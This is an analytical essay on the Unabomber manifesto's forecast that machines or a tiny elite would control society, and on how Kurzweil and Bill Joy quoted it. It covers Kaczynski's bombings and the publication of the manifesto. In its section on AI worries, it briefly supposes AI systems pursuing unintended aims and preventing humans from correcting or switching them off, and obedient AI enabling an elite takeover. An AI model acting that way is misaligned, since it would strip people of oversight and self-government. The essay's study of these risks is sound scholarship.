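# Elite control of intelligent machines in the Unabomber manifesto and Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

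## The two texts and their authors

"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" is an essay that the American computer scientist Bill Joy published in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the building of materials and machines at the scale of atoms) could make human beings an endangered species. Early in the essay he quoted a long passage about intelligent machines from *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), the manifesto that Theodore Kaczynski, the serial bomber whom the FBI called the Unabomber, had issued under the initials FC. In the passage, Kaczynski supposed that machines would one day do everything better than people, and he described two possible outcomes. Either people come to depend on the machines' decisions until the machines are in effective control, or a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and has no further use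 for everybody else. Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have since discussed the loss of control to machines at great length. They have written less about an elite ruling through obedient machines, and the idea's association with Kaczynski may be one reason.

### Kaczynski and the bombings

Kaczynski (1942–2023) grew up in Chicago, skipped two school grades and entered Harvard at 16. According to Alabama Public Radio's obituary, *Ted Kaczynski, known as the 'Unabomber,' has died in prison* (2023), he went on to graduate study at the University of Michigan, published papers in respected mathematics journals, and took a teaching post at the University of California at Berkeley, which he quit abruptly. In 1971 he bought an acre and a half outside Lincoln, Montana, where he built a cabin without heating, plumbing or electricity and lived on a few hundred dollars a year.

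Between 1978 and 1995 Kaczynski mailed or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. The dead were Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer rental store; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive; and Gilbert Murray, a timber industry lobbyist. In June 1993 two bombs, two days apart, maimed Charles Epstein, a geneticist, and David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. Gary Wright, who picked up a bomb behind a Salt Lake City computer store in 1987, still had shrapnel in his skin eleven years later. Because Kaczynski's targets included people in computing, some of the people with most reason to discuss his views on intelligent machines were his victims' colleagues.

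Kaczynski gave more than one account of why he killed. In paragraph 96 of the manifesto, writing as FC, he argued that the mass media swamp anything an unknown writer publishes, and that to make a lasting impression on the public "we've had to kill people." But in a journal entry of April 1971 he wrote that he acted "merely from a desire for revenge," and in other entries, which prosecutors released before his sentencing, he again gave personal revenge as his motive and disclaimed any philosophical justification. According to the *Los Angeles Times* report *Unrepentant Unabomber Gets 4 Life Sentences* (1998), Kaczynski told the court that the prosecutors' account was false and that they hoped to discredit his ideas by discrediting him. The journals are probably the better evidence of his motive, since he wasn't writing them to win over the public. They have no bearing on whether his argument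 about machines is sound, though they may well have affected who was willing to cite it.

Kaczynski's sanity was also at issue in the case. Sally Johnson, a psychiatrist who interviewed him in prison, diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia. Kaczynski rejected the diagnosis, tried to dismiss his lawyers when they prepared an insanity defence, and in January 1998 pleaded guilty rather than let them present it. In May the judge sentenced him to four life terms plus 30 years. He died in a federal prison medical centre in June 2023. The Associated Press's sources said he died by suicide (WHYY, *'Unabomber' Ted Kaczynski died by suicide in prison medical center*, 2023). Daryl Johnson, an analyst of domestic terrorism, told the agency that Kaczynski had become "an iconic figure for both the far-right and far-left."

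### How the manifesto came into print

By the summer of 1995 an FBI task force of 80 people had collected more than 20,000 tips from the public and had no good suspect. Kaczynski then sent a typescript of about 35,000 words to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. *FBI said it counseled papers publishing Unabomber's manifesto*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, records that the *Post* received its copy on 28 June and told the FBI. *To End Killing, Unabomber's Text Printed* (1995), a *New York Times* report that ran in Spokane's *The Spokesman-Review*, sets out his terms. If one of the papers printed the text within three months, and three annual sequels after it, he would stop killing people, though not necessarily stop damaging property. If neither did, he would send a bomb to an unspecified destination "with intent to kill." The publishers had reason to believe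 the bomb threat, because he had killed Murray in April. Around the same time as the offer, he also threatened to blow up an airliner out of Los Angeles. He soon called that threat a prank, but it severely disrupted air travel and mail delivery.

The two publishers, Donald Graham of the *Post* and Arthur Sulzberger Jr. of the *Times*, consulted the government for most of the three months. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh then recommended publication on public safety grounds. On Tuesday 19 September 1995, days before the deadline, the *Post* carried the whole text as an eight-page pullout in all 850,000 copies, and the two companies split the cost. The *Los Angeles Times* report *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript* (1995) gives Sulzberger's reasoning that the papers would have made a good deal if the bomber kept his promise, and would have lost the price of the newsprint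 if he went on killing.

Critics thought his reasoning was incomplete. Everette Dennis, who directed a media research centre at Columbia University, said that the papers had let a terrorist hold them hostage and had invited similar demands. The forensic psychologist Reid Meloy called the decision foolish and predicted that it would do nothing to stop the bombings. Investigators who favoured publication hoped that a reader would recognise the writing style.

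Linda Patrik, who was married to Kaczynski's brother David, had felt uneasy about her brother-in-law before she saw the manifesto, and she persuaded her husband to read a copy at the library. After two months of argument, the couple gave some of Kaczynski's letters to a private investigator, who passed them to a former FBI specialist. His analysts judged that the same person had probably written the letters and the manifesto. A lawyer then contacted the FBI. In April 1996 agents arrested Kaczynski at the cabin, where they found two finished bombs. Publishing the manifesto had led to his capture, so it is impossible to know whether he would have honoured the bargain for long.

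### Joy, Sun and *Wired*

Joy, by contrast, had spent his career in the computer industry. Born in 1954, he was in 2000 the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, which he had co-founded in 1982. Sun was a large Californian maker of powerful computers for engineers, businesses and internet companies. Before that, as a graduate student at Berkeley, he had been a principal author of Berkeley Unix, a version of the Unix operating system (the software that manages a computer's files, programs and hardware). He wrote its text editor, vi, which programmers still use, and a version of the code that lets computers exchange data over the internet. At Sun he contributed to the company's processors and to the programming language Java. He and Kaczynski had both spent time at Michigan and Berkeley, some years apart.

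This record shaped how people responded to him. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote one of the best-known replies to the essay, took care to call him "no luddite" and an awe-inspiring technologist before they disagreed with him. In a newspaper article in *Manifest Technology* that October, Dixon (2000) described the essay as a controversial cover story in which Joy challenged technologists to consider the moral issues of their work. Because Joy had built part of the technology he worried about, critics could not dismiss his fears by saying that he didn't understand computers.

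Joy's essay was more surprising because it appeared in *Wired*. The San Francisco monthly, founded in 1993, covered computing and the internet as business, politics and culture. Its readers mostly worked in the technology industry or admired it, and its tone was usually optimistic. The April 2000 issue also came out near the peak of the boom in internet shares, an odd time for a founder of Sun to suggest that some research should stop.

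### From the *Post* to *Wired*

The passage went from the Unabomber's typescript to the cover story of a technology magazine in three steps over less than five years.

The passage on intelligent machines appeared in the *Washington Post* on 19 September 1995 as three numbered paragraphs, 172 to 174, deep inside a text that deals mostly with the psychology of the political left, the human need for goals, the impossibility of reforming industrial society, and the need for a revolution to destroy it. Few readers probably noticed the passage. The *Los Angeles Times* summary of the manifesto that morning covered the damage done by industry, the loss of self-esteem and the call for revolution, but did not mention intelligent machines. The same article quoted the author Kirkpatrick Sale, who found the text so wooden and repetitive that he thought only the most dedicated readers would stay awake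 past its opening paragraphs.

In January 1999 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil reprinted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book about how computers would overtake human intelligence during the twenty-first century. Kurzweil was optimistic about that prospect, but critics had faulted an earlier book of his for neglecting the dangers of technology, so he gave them more room in this one. The reprint brought the passage to a new audience of people already interested in thinking machines, who could read it without the manifesto's pages on leftism.

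Finally, Joy quoted the passage in his April 2000 essay. He had found it in Kurzweil's book, not in the *Post*, after talking with Kurzweil in a hotel bar at Lake Tahoe in 1998. Most people who know what Kaczynski wrote about AI know it from Joy's essay.

When the *Post* published the manifesto in 1995, its readers did not know what person or group had written it, or whether they would kill again. By the time Kurzweil's book came out, the author had been identified as Kaczynski, a convicted murderer serving a life sentence, and his psychiatric diagnosis had been published. Quoting the manifesto in 1999 or 2000 therefore meant choosing to quote Kaczynski, and Kurzweil and Joy each had to explain that choice to their readers.

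### Two worries about AI

Kaczynski's two futures correspond roughly to two worries that people now keep apart under names newer than either text.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Suppose a company instructs a system to reduce customer complaints, and the system deletes them. Someone notices and fixes a fault on this scale. The worry is that far more capable systems could pursue a mistaken aim across a whole economy and prevent anyone from correcting them or switching them off, in which case humans would have lost control of the machines.

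*Power concentration* means that a small group gains lasting control over a society, in this case by using AI that obeys it. Suppose a president replaces soldiers, police officers and tax officials with AI systems that carry out his orders exactly. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official may leak a document or work slowly. The AI systems do none of this, so the president no longer has to stay on good terms with the people they replaced. An engineer who inspected the systems would find no fault in them, because they do what their user wants.

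Better methods for making AI follow instructions would fix the complaints system, but they would also help the president, whose hold on the country depends on machines that never disobey. This doesn't make work on misalignment a mistake, since a society whose AI obeys nobody has a problem at least as bad. But solving misalignment would not settle who gives the orders. Both problems could also happen in turn, if a group seized power with the help of AI and then lost control of the AI.

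The match with Kaczynski's text is only rough because people can lose control of machines that have no wrong aims. In paragraph 173, FC proposed that people might drift into dependence on machines because machine-made decisions would bring better results, so the machines would not have to seize power. This loss of control need not involve misalignment in the sense just given.

A third term, *existential risk*, covers the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A misaligned system that killed everyone would meet the first half of this definition. Rule by a small group is harder to classify because the species survives and some of its members live extremely well. It would meet only the second half, and only if the rule were permanent and the loss to everyone else drastic. People who worry chiefly about extinction can therefore regard elite rule as a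 lesser problem, or as one for others to study, without denying that it would be terrible.

These distinctions affect what counts as evidence about the essay's influence. A writer can cite Joy on runaway robots or engineered plagues without discussing the elite, so a long list of citations would not show that anyone had taken up Kaczynski's account of power. A writer may also have thought hard about AI in the hands of a few without having read either man. How did readers in 2000 receive the worry about an elite once Joy had presented it? Did later writers on AI risk really neglect Kaczynski's account of it, and if so, why?

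## The manifesto's argument that a small elite would control the machines

The manifesto's forecast begins in paragraph 171, where FC supposed that the revolution it calls for had not happened and that industrial society would survive the next several decades, work out its bugs and then run smoothly. He asked what kind of society that would be. His answer runs to paragraph 179 and is structured like a decision tree. At each fork he made a supposition about machines, or about the people in charge of them, and followed it to an outcome.

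### The forks

The manifesto first supposes that computer scientists can build machines that do everything better than human beings. Vast, organised systems of machines would then do all the work, and no human effort would be needed. People would either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control of them.

Paragraph 173 of the manifesto covers the case in which people let the machines make the decisions. The manifesto declines to predict what would happen to people in that case, on the grounds that nobody can guess how such machines would behave. But it argues that people might gradually hand over decisions because the machines got better results, until the decisions needed to keep society going were too complex for any human being to make. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide."

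In paragraph 174, FC considers a future in which humans keep control of the machines. The average man might still control his own car or personal computer, but a "tiny elite" would control the large systems, as FC thought was already the case in 1995. FC expected two things to change. Improved techniques would give the elite more control over everyone else, and because human work would no longer be necessary, the masses would be "superfluous, a useless burden on the system."

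The techniques FC had in mind included police and surveillance, as well as the propaganda, drugs, mass entertainment, educational psychology and gene therapy he had discussed earlier in the manifesto. In paragraph 152 he wrote that control of this kind would probably arise without any totalitarian intention. Doctors, parents and officials would adopt each technique to solve a real problem, such as alcoholism or crime, and the public would put up no effective resistance because each step would be small and look beneficial.

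The two differences matter most together. A government that needs its people's work has to keep them alive and reasonably fit, even if it can control them, and one that can't control them has to worry about a revolt, even if it doesn't need their work. The elite in paragraph 174 has neither problem, so the fate of everyone else depends on what the elite is like.

FC wrote that a ruthless elite might exterminate the mass of humanity. A humane one might use propaganda, or other psychological or biological techniques, to lower the birth rate until everyone else died out. But he gave the most space to an elite of "soft-hearted liberals" who would act as good shepherds. They would satisfy everyone's physical needs, raise all children in psychologically hygienic conditions, give everyone a wholesome hobby, and give "treatment" to anyone who became dissatisfied. He thought life under the shepherds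 would be purposeless because it would frustrate the power process, his term for the human need to set goals, work for them and attain them. The shepherds would therefore have to engineer people, either to remove the need or to divert it into the hobby. The engineered people might be happy, but they would not be free and would have "the status of domestic animals."

In paragraph 175, FC then considered what would happen if computer scientists failed to develop intelligent machines. Machines would still take over the simpler tasks, leaving a growing surplus of people who couldn't acquire the training that the remaining jobs demanded. He thought this was happening already. Those who kept their jobs would have to be ever more skilled, reliable and docile. But society might find competitiveness useful and so encourage an endless contest for prestige and power, in which very few people would ever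 reach the top. Much of the elite-control scenario therefore doesn't depend on intelligent machines. Without them, though, the elite would still need a large number of workers, so it would have much less reason to get rid of the public.

In paragraph 176 Kaczynski considered combinations of these cases. Machines might do the important work while people kept busy shining each other's shoes, driving each other around in taxis, making handicrafts and waiting on tables. He called this "a thoroughly contemptible way for the human race to end up" and expected many people to turn to drugs, crime, cults and hate groups unless they were engineered to accept it. He gave no evidence for this prediction, and many people already do such work without turning to any of these. He didn't claim to have covered every possible future, but he said he could imagine no plausible one that was any better. In paragraph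 179 he concluded that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences."

### What the argument takes for granted

Paragraph 174 is fewer than 300 words long, and several of its steps depend on unstated assumptions. One is that somebody has solved the problem of controlling the machines. Yet the previous paragraph's account of how people lose control applies to an elite as well as to a democracy. A small ruling group would also face problems that grew more complex every year, and it would also get better results by letting the machines decide. The elite might set the goals and leave the means to the machines, as a minister does with a department, but it would not really be in charge if it couldn't tell whether the machines' reports were true. The reasons for expecting people to drift into dependence on machines are therefore also reasons to doubt that an elite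 would stay in control for long.

The argument also assumes that the elite can keep the large machines to itself. In 1995 it was easy to tell a personal computer from the systems that ran a bank or an army. But if machines can do everything better than people, an ordinary household's machine can too. Its owners might live well without anybody's permission, though the machine would still need electricity, raw materials and somewhere to work. People who owned no land, mine or power station would depend on whoever did, and they couldn't defend themselves against an army of other machines. The assumption is therefore plausible, but it concerns ownership of land, energy and weapons at least as much as ownership of computers. FC did not explain how a tiny elite would come to hold all of these.

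He also wrote about the elite as if it had one temperament and made one decision, although in paragraph 163 he allowed that the future system might consist of several organisations that both cooperated and competed, as governments and corporations already did. Having several elites would make the future harder to predict but not obviously safer. One might exterminate its people while another fed them. Elites might also court the public for support against each other. Past elites have done so largely because the public could offer them votes, taxes and soldiers, but an elite whose machines did all the work and all the fighting would have little use for taxpayers or soldiers. Competition could even make things worse, if an elite that spent resources on its people fell behind one that didn't.

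The manifesto predicts that people will be at the elite's mercy once nobody needs their work. Its most important assumption is that their work is what protects them now. This is only partly true. Strikers have won concessions because they could stop production, and Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, near the end of a war for which it had conscripted them by the million. But slave owners badly needed their slaves' work and gave them no rights in return. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold their work, which takes some freedom. Modern states also look after many people who produce little or nothing, such as pensioners and severely disabled people.

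More than twenty years after the manifesto, Kaczynski (2020) responded to that last point in *Anti-Tech Revolution* (first edition 2016). He accepted that governments, companies and unions take care of people who are useless to them, but he thought they do so only because they still need everybody else. Useful people, he argued, feel compassion for those who can't work, and would bitterly resent a system that they expected to discard them in old age. Once the system has no use for anyone, their resentment no longer matters. This is a good reason to doubt that present care for an unproductive minority would extend to an unproductive majority. It is weaker as an account of why people care for each other, because the people in charge may feel compassion too.

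Even if rights did grow out of the need for labour, they might outlast it. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it remained one after oil gave the state a large income that didn't come from its citizens' work. In several Gulf monarchies, where the oil came first, the rulers give citizens generous benefits and little say in government. These comparisons suggest that the institutions in place before the money arrives matter a great deal. But all of these states still need human police officers, soldiers and officials, unlike the elite in paragraph 174. A court can't protect anyone from the elite if the elite's own machines have to carry out the judgment. On the other hand, the need for workers would probably decline over years, and people who saw it coming could demand a share in the machines, or legal limits on their use, while they could still go on strike. FC would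 probably have replied that people don't resist changes that arrive in small steps.

Kaczynski's verdict on the soft-hearted liberals depends on his theory of the power process. A reader who rejects that theory, and thinks friends, children and hobbies can make a full life, may find the shepherds' society attractive. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen, in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, judged that Kaczynski's arguments rely on highly implausible philosophical premises. But the comparison with domestic animals makes sense without the theory. A well-fed dog can do nothing if its owner decides not to keep it, and people under the shepherds would be in the same position even if they enjoyed their lives.

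### A general strike in two economies

The argument about labour, which several recent writers on AI have made in their own terms, is easier to assess with some invented numbers. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year, of which labour contributes 60, and a general strike would reduce output by exactly what labour contributes. Supporting the whole population takes 20 units. Later, better machines raise output to 1,000 units. Labour now contributes only 20 of them, and supporting everyone still takes 20.

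| | Earlier economy | Later economy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Output lost in a general strike | 60 (60%) | 20 (2%) |
| Cost of supporting everyone | 20 (20%) | 20 (2%) |
| Elite's net gain from abandoning everyone | −40 | 0 |

In the earlier economy, an elite that abandoned the population would save 20 units and lose 60, so even a completely selfish elite would keep people alive. In the later economy, it would save 20 and lose 20, so it would have no material reason to prefer either choice. If labour's contribution then fell to nothing, the elite would gain by abandoning everyone, but only 2% of output. If output grew tenfold again, the gain would be 0.2%.

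Workers do lose their leverage in this example, as FC expected. But his word "burden" doesn't fit the later economy well, because an elite rich enough to do without workers can also support them with almost no sacrifice. If it kills them or lets them die out, it will probably be for some reason other than expense, such as fear, contempt, or a desire for the land they live on. If it supports them, it will be because of its own scruples or because laws and institutions still restrain it. The outcome therefore depends on motives and institutions, but FC described the elite's motives in only a few adjectives and didn't discuss institutions.

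This simple example omits some things that could change the answer. A few workers in critical jobs, such as power grid operators, can stop far more than their share of output, so the last 2% might have disproportionate leverage until machines replace them too. The cost of supporting people stays at 20 only if they accept the old standard of living, and it rises if they expect a share of the growth. If land or energy becomes scarce, the elite may start to see the fields that feed people as space for more machines, and the burden might not shrink at all.

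### The elite and the technological system

Kaczynski wanted nobody to have the machines, though paragraph 174, read alone, could suggest that he opposed oligarchy and wanted the public to control them. FC called for a revolution against the economic and technological basis of society, not against governments. Public ownership of the machines, or democratic oversight of their owners, would not have addressed his complaint that industry deprives people of dignity and autonomy.

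In paragraph 163, Kaczynski predicted that only a small number of people would have any real power, and that the system would regulate even their behaviour, just as politicians and executives in his own time kept their positions only by staying within narrow limits. Elite rule was probably not his main worry, because in paragraph 195 he accepted the risk that an attempt to overthrow the system might end with dictators in charge of it. He thought the difference between a democratic industrial society and a dictatorial one was small compared with the difference between either of them and a society without industry. He added that one might even argue that dictators would be preferable, because their inefficiency would make the system more likely to break down.

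The manifesto returns to the elite in paragraphs 190 and 191, which discuss strategy. FC advised revolutionaries to draw the line of conflict between the mass of the people and the "power-holding elite," by which he meant politicians, scientists, senior executives, government officials and others like them. This group is much larger than the tiny elite of paragraph 174, and it includes the kinds of people to whom Kaczynski had sent bombs. FC advised revolutionaries not to condemn ordinary Americans for what they buy, but to portray the average American as a victim of the advertising industry, which had tricked him into buying junk. He said that either account fitted the facts, but that it was generally better strategically not to blame the public. He warned against encouraging most other conflicts, such as those between nations or ethnic groups, because each side would want more technology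 to beat the other.

This advice is a reason to read paragraph 174 warily. A writer who recommends setting the public against an elite to destabilise society has a motive to describe a future in which the elite disposes of the public. Still, FC probably believed the forecast and also saw that it was useful. In paragraph 187, he told revolutionaries never to distort the facts intentionally when addressing intelligent readers, and paragraph 174 is consistent with the more guarded things he wrote about power elsewhere.

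### *Anti-Tech Revolution* and the end of the elite

Kaczynski argued in the first chapter of his later book that no society's development can ever be subject to rational human control, which casts doubt on whether any elite could stay in control for long. His argument rests partly on complexity. To calculate a rational system of prices for the American economy alone, he wrote, planners would have to handle some sixty trillion simultaneous equations. In a chaotic system, each small extension of a forecast requires an exponential improvement in the data. More powerful computers wouldn't help a society predict its own future, because the computers would be part of the society and would make it more complex. One of the authors he quoted on the unpredictability of complex systems was Bill Joy, who had made the remark in the *Wired* essay while discussing Kaczynski's own passage about machines.

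The rest of the case concerns the limits on rulers' power. Kaczynski quoted President Truman's complaint that his job was mainly to persuade people to do what they should have done anyway. He noted that Stalin's government passed laws to keep workers in their jobs, but workers kept changing jobs at a high rate because factories were short of labour. Hitler knew that many of his generals opposed him and that some wanted to remove him, but he never purged the army as thoroughly as Stalin had because he needed experienced officers to achieve the conquests he wanted.

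These examples are much less convincing when applied to the elite-control branch. Truman, Stalin and Hitler depended on the work of human subordinates, whereas paragraph 174 describes an elite that needs no one's work. A ruler whose machines did all the fighting could dismiss every general. The points about complexity would still hold, but they count against the more ambitious goal of steering a society's development over centuries. An elite unable to do that could still exterminate or abandon the public. Kaczynski also raised the problem of succession. He imagined a line of all-powerful rulers, or of ruling groups with perhaps fewer than six members, and objected that each would push society in a slightly different direction. That is a serious obstacle to a consistent long-term plan, but extermination would need only one ruler to decide on it.

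In the second chapter, Kaczynski gave a stronger reason to doubt the elite's future. His argument concerned self-propagating systems, his term for organisms or organisations that tend to preserve and spread themselves, such as companies, political parties and states. He argued that competition favours those that pursue short-term power and ignore the long-term consequences. His example was a forest divided among small kingdoms. A kingdom that clears more land can feed more people and raise a bigger army, so the reckless kingdoms conquer the careful ones, and eventually all of them collapse because the trees are gone. He expected that, with fast worldwide transport and communication, a few global systems would compete in the same way and wreck the planet.

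The manifesto had described a single elite with a single policy. Kaczynski later argued that such unity could not last. Even if one system defeated all its outside enemies, he thought, its most powerful parts would turn on each other and new rivals would grow up within it.

Kaczynski also wrote that when people are no longer useful to the dominant systems, "humans—elite or not—will be eliminated." To survive, he argued, people would have to be worth more than machines relative to the cost of maintaining them, and machines cost much less to maintain. The machines wouldn't need to match people in general intelligence. They could be hopeless at art, conversation and tact, as long as they made better technical decisions about the survival and spread of the system they served. If the elimination didn't happen abruptly, he expected it to happen in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion.

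In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, this argument is part of an attack on technologists such as Ray Kurzweil who hoped to live for centuries or forever. Kaczynski thought that only a small minority would get such lifespans, if they were possible at all, and that even they would not keep them. If they merged with machines, competition would force them to replace their human parts as soon as artificial ones gave better value, and to shed compassion, the desire for freedom and anything else that made them less useful. *Anti-Tech Revolution* leaves no human being in control, unlike the 1995 manifesto, which had imagined rule by a ruthless or humane elite.

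The later argument is consistent with his view that nobody controls the system. An elite that did control it could order the machines to look after its members, so the conclusion depends on competition being fierce enough to override that order, and it is not clear that it would be. Supporting eight billion people might noticeably handicap a system competing with others, but supporting a few thousand would use almost none of a rich system's resources. The manifesto's version, in which the elite survives, may therefore be more plausible on this point.

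### Earlier versions of the idea

Kaczynski didn't claim to have invented the view that technology had escaped human control. In *Forward to Technological Slavery*, which introduces a collection of his writings, he gave particular credit to the French thinker Jacques Ellul. Ellul had argued in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964) that the search for the most efficient method in every activity had become a force of its own. UnHerd reports that Sean Fleming, a researcher at Cambridge, traced the manifesto's ideas to Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. Morris had compared people in modern cities to captive animals, and Seligman had studied how animals and people give up trying when nothing they do makes a difference. The manifesto's image of people kept by shepherds as domestic animals, with their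 power process frustrated, clearly resembles both men's ideas.

Ellul's work helps explain the machine-control branch and Kaczynski's hostility to the system as a whole, but it doesn't explain the elite-control branch well. Ellul described a technology that nobody directs, which doesn't fit easily with a tiny group that firmly controls the machines. Other writers had come closer to paragraph 174, but Fleming found that many of the manifesto's similarities to earlier books were coincidental, so a resemblance is weak evidence that Kaczynski had read the earlier book.

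The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had put together the main elements of this argument by 1950. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he predicted that automatic machines would leave the average person with nothing to sell that anyone would want to buy. The following year he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, to warn that automatic factories would cause unemployment. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he discussed a French reviewer's fear that a machine might one day take over government. Wiener thought the real danger was that a person or a small group would use such machines to increase their control over the rest of humanity, and he did not find the machine frightening in itself.

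Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), is set in an America where managers and engineers run automatic factories and hardly anyone else has useful work. Most men have to choose between the army and a public works corps that mends roads. They have houses and appliances but little self-respect, much as FC later imagined in his paragraphs on the shepherds and on make-work. Vonnegut also anticipated the idea that the elite might not be safe. One of his engineers loses his job after inventing a device that does it. When the public revolts and smashes the machines, some of the rebels start repairing them almost at once.

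In March 1964 a committee of economists, scientists and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automatic machinery would make output almost unlimited while requiring less and less human labour, and so would break the link between jobs and income. They proposed guaranteeing everyone an adequate income as a right. They were wrong about the timing, since employment in the United States grew for decades afterwards. They shared much of FC's premise about labour but drew the opposite conclusion, because they believed a government could create a new institution before workers lost their bargaining power. Neither Vonnegut nor the committee seems to have considered that the people in charge of the machines might want to get rid of everyone else.

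## How Kurzweil and Joy used the passage

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil opened a section with paragraphs 172 to 174 of the manifesto. He left out paragraph 171, in which Kaczynski supposed that the revolution had not happened. He also ended the excerpt before Kaczynski considered what would follow if computer scientists failed to develop intelligent machines, and concluded that people should get rid of the industrial system. Readers therefore saw a forecast about intelligent machines, with no sign that its author was recruiting revolutionaries. The excerpt still contains the phrase "the power process," which Kaczynski had explained much earlier in the manifesto, and a "we" that Kurzweil's readers could not identify.

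Kurzweil also changed the passage's heading from the manifesto's "The Future" to "The New Luddite Challenge," a reference to the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. His heading suits a dispute about whether to have the machines at all better than it suits paragraph 174, where the machines work as intended and the trouble is that very few people control them.

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy recalled that readers of the book didn't learn who wrote the passage until they turned the page. Kurzweil printed Kaczynski's name directly below the last paragraph, so the surprise may have been an accident of layout. But he seems to have liked the effect. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he quoted another paragraph of the manifesto as the work of "one observer" and named Kaczynski only afterwards.

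### Kurzweil's replies

After the excerpt, Kurzweil told the story of the weavers of Nottingham, who had made a modest living from family businesses until textile machines ruined them. "Economic power passed from the weaving families to the owners of the machines," he wrote. This is the closest his commentary comes to paragraph 174, but he went on to discuss jobs, not owners. About a third of American civilians had jobs in 1870 and about two thirds in 1998, and output per person grew at least tenfold over the same period. He argued that automation had removed jobs at the bottom of the skill ladder and created more at the top.

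These figures don't refute Kaczynski's argument, because he supposed that machines would do everything better than people. Kurzweil knew the trend had a limit and asked what would happen when the ladder rose beyond any human being's abilities. He answered that people would have to merge with their technology. If everyone did so successfully, nobody would be superfluous. But everyone would have to be able to afford it, and a person with a machine added would have to be worth more than the machine alone. Kaczynski later denied this second condition in *Anti-Tech Revolution*.

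In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's worry that the rich might gain opportunities from these technologies that others would lack. Kurzweil said that this would be nothing new, and that rapid improvement in price and performance would soon make the technologies cheap. He may have been right about access, but paragraph 174 concerns control, and owning a cheap phone gives no one a say in how the phone company runs its network. Kaczynski had already granted that the average man would have his own car and personal computer.

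The chapter of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that contains the excerpt ends with a conversation between Kurzweil and Molly, an invented reader, in which neither mentions the elite. Molly describes the passage as a warning that people might drift into dependence on machines, and asks whether they already have. Kurzweil agrees that they have, but says the machines aren't yet intelligent enough for the rest of the forecast to come true.

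They spent longer on whether Kurzweil should have quoted Kaczynski. Molly complained that he was discrediting the Luddites by making a murderer their spokesman. Kurzweil first defended the quotation as an example of violent opposition to technology, then admitted that he "was surprised how much of Kaczynski's manifesto" he agreed with. He also quoted another paragraph, about medicine, and accepted its argument that a society can't keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad ones, because advanced treatments depend on chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich economy. He thought the good outweighed the bad, but called this a belief he couldn't easily demonstrate. He replied "Yeah, basically" when Molly asked if he would risk the survival of the human race for what he had called a spiritual quest.

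Kurzweil also told Molly that terrorism works. He said that when an author's actions are evil and crazy, part of the mind concludes that the thesis must be too, but another part suspects that anyone who feels so strongly may have a point. Molly thought that terrorism only makes people dismiss the terrorist's views. Kurzweil's book partly supports both positions, since he took the manifesto seriously but needed several pages to justify quoting it.

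In the next chapter, set in 2009, Kurzweil predicted two developments that would be useful to an elite that wanted to rule without the public's consent, though he did not mention the elite-control branch. The first was an underclass that the skill ladder had left far behind and that public assistance and general affluence had "politically neutralized." The second was warfare dominated by intelligent unmanned aircraft, with humans mostly far from the battle. Kurzweil presented these under separate headings as features of a prosperous and fairly peaceful world, and he expected the underclass to stay about the same size.

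By 2005, Joy's essay had made Kurzweil the optimist in a running public debate about the dangers of technology. Kurzweil devoted a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* to those dangers, and in it he asked, "Who is controlling the nanobots?" He wrote that a government, an extremist group or one clever person might put trillions of these microscopic robots into a population's food or water and use them to monitor, influence or even control what people think and do. Paragraph 174 had predicted that improved techniques would give the elite greater control over the masses, and nanobots used this way would be an extreme example of such a technique. Kurzweil called the problem serious but "nonexistential," gave it one paragraph, and expected people to devise countermeasures.

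Elsewhere in the chapter, Kurzweil argued that totalitarian rule was unlikely because cheap, decentralised communication spreads power. His example was the Soviet coup of August 1991, whose failure he credited to a clandestine network of fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers rather than to Boris Yeltsin standing on a tank. The network helped people find out what was happening, but the coup also failed because soldiers and KGB special forces were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament. An elite with obedient machines wouldn't need the cooperation of armed men.

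Molly returned at the end of the chapter and complained that she would be a hapless bystander while good and bad nanobots fought each other. Kurzweil asked how much influence she had over the world's nuclear weapons. She answered that she at least had a vote, and he assured her, "There's no reason for that to change." Kaczynski had given a reason in paragraph 174, which describes a future in which nobody needs the voters' work any more.

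Kurzweil never answered the elite-control branch directly in his commentary on the excerpt, in these conversations or in the 2005 chapter. He expected power to spread because people would merge with machines, prices would fall and communication would improve, but he didn't consider what would happen if an elite had already secured the large systems. Perhaps his best argument against the branch is one he made about something else, that "intelligence is inherently impossible to control," because a greater intelligence will always find a way round measures that a lesser one has designed. If he was right, no elite could command machines cleverer than itself for long. It would then face the same danger as everybody else, and Kurzweil admitted he had no certain protection against that. He hoped the machines would share human values because people would have built these machines into their own bodies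 and societies.

### Joy's move from the elite to the lone attacker

Joy read the passage in a partial preprint that Kurzweil gave him in the hotel bar. Kurzweil had been telling the philosopher John Searle that people were going to become robots or fuse with them, and Searle had objected that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy was more struck by how soon intelligent robots might arrive. He had expected progress in computer chips to slow around 2010. But in 1999 a physicist told him that circuits made from individual molecules had become practical, and Joy concluded that by 2030 people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

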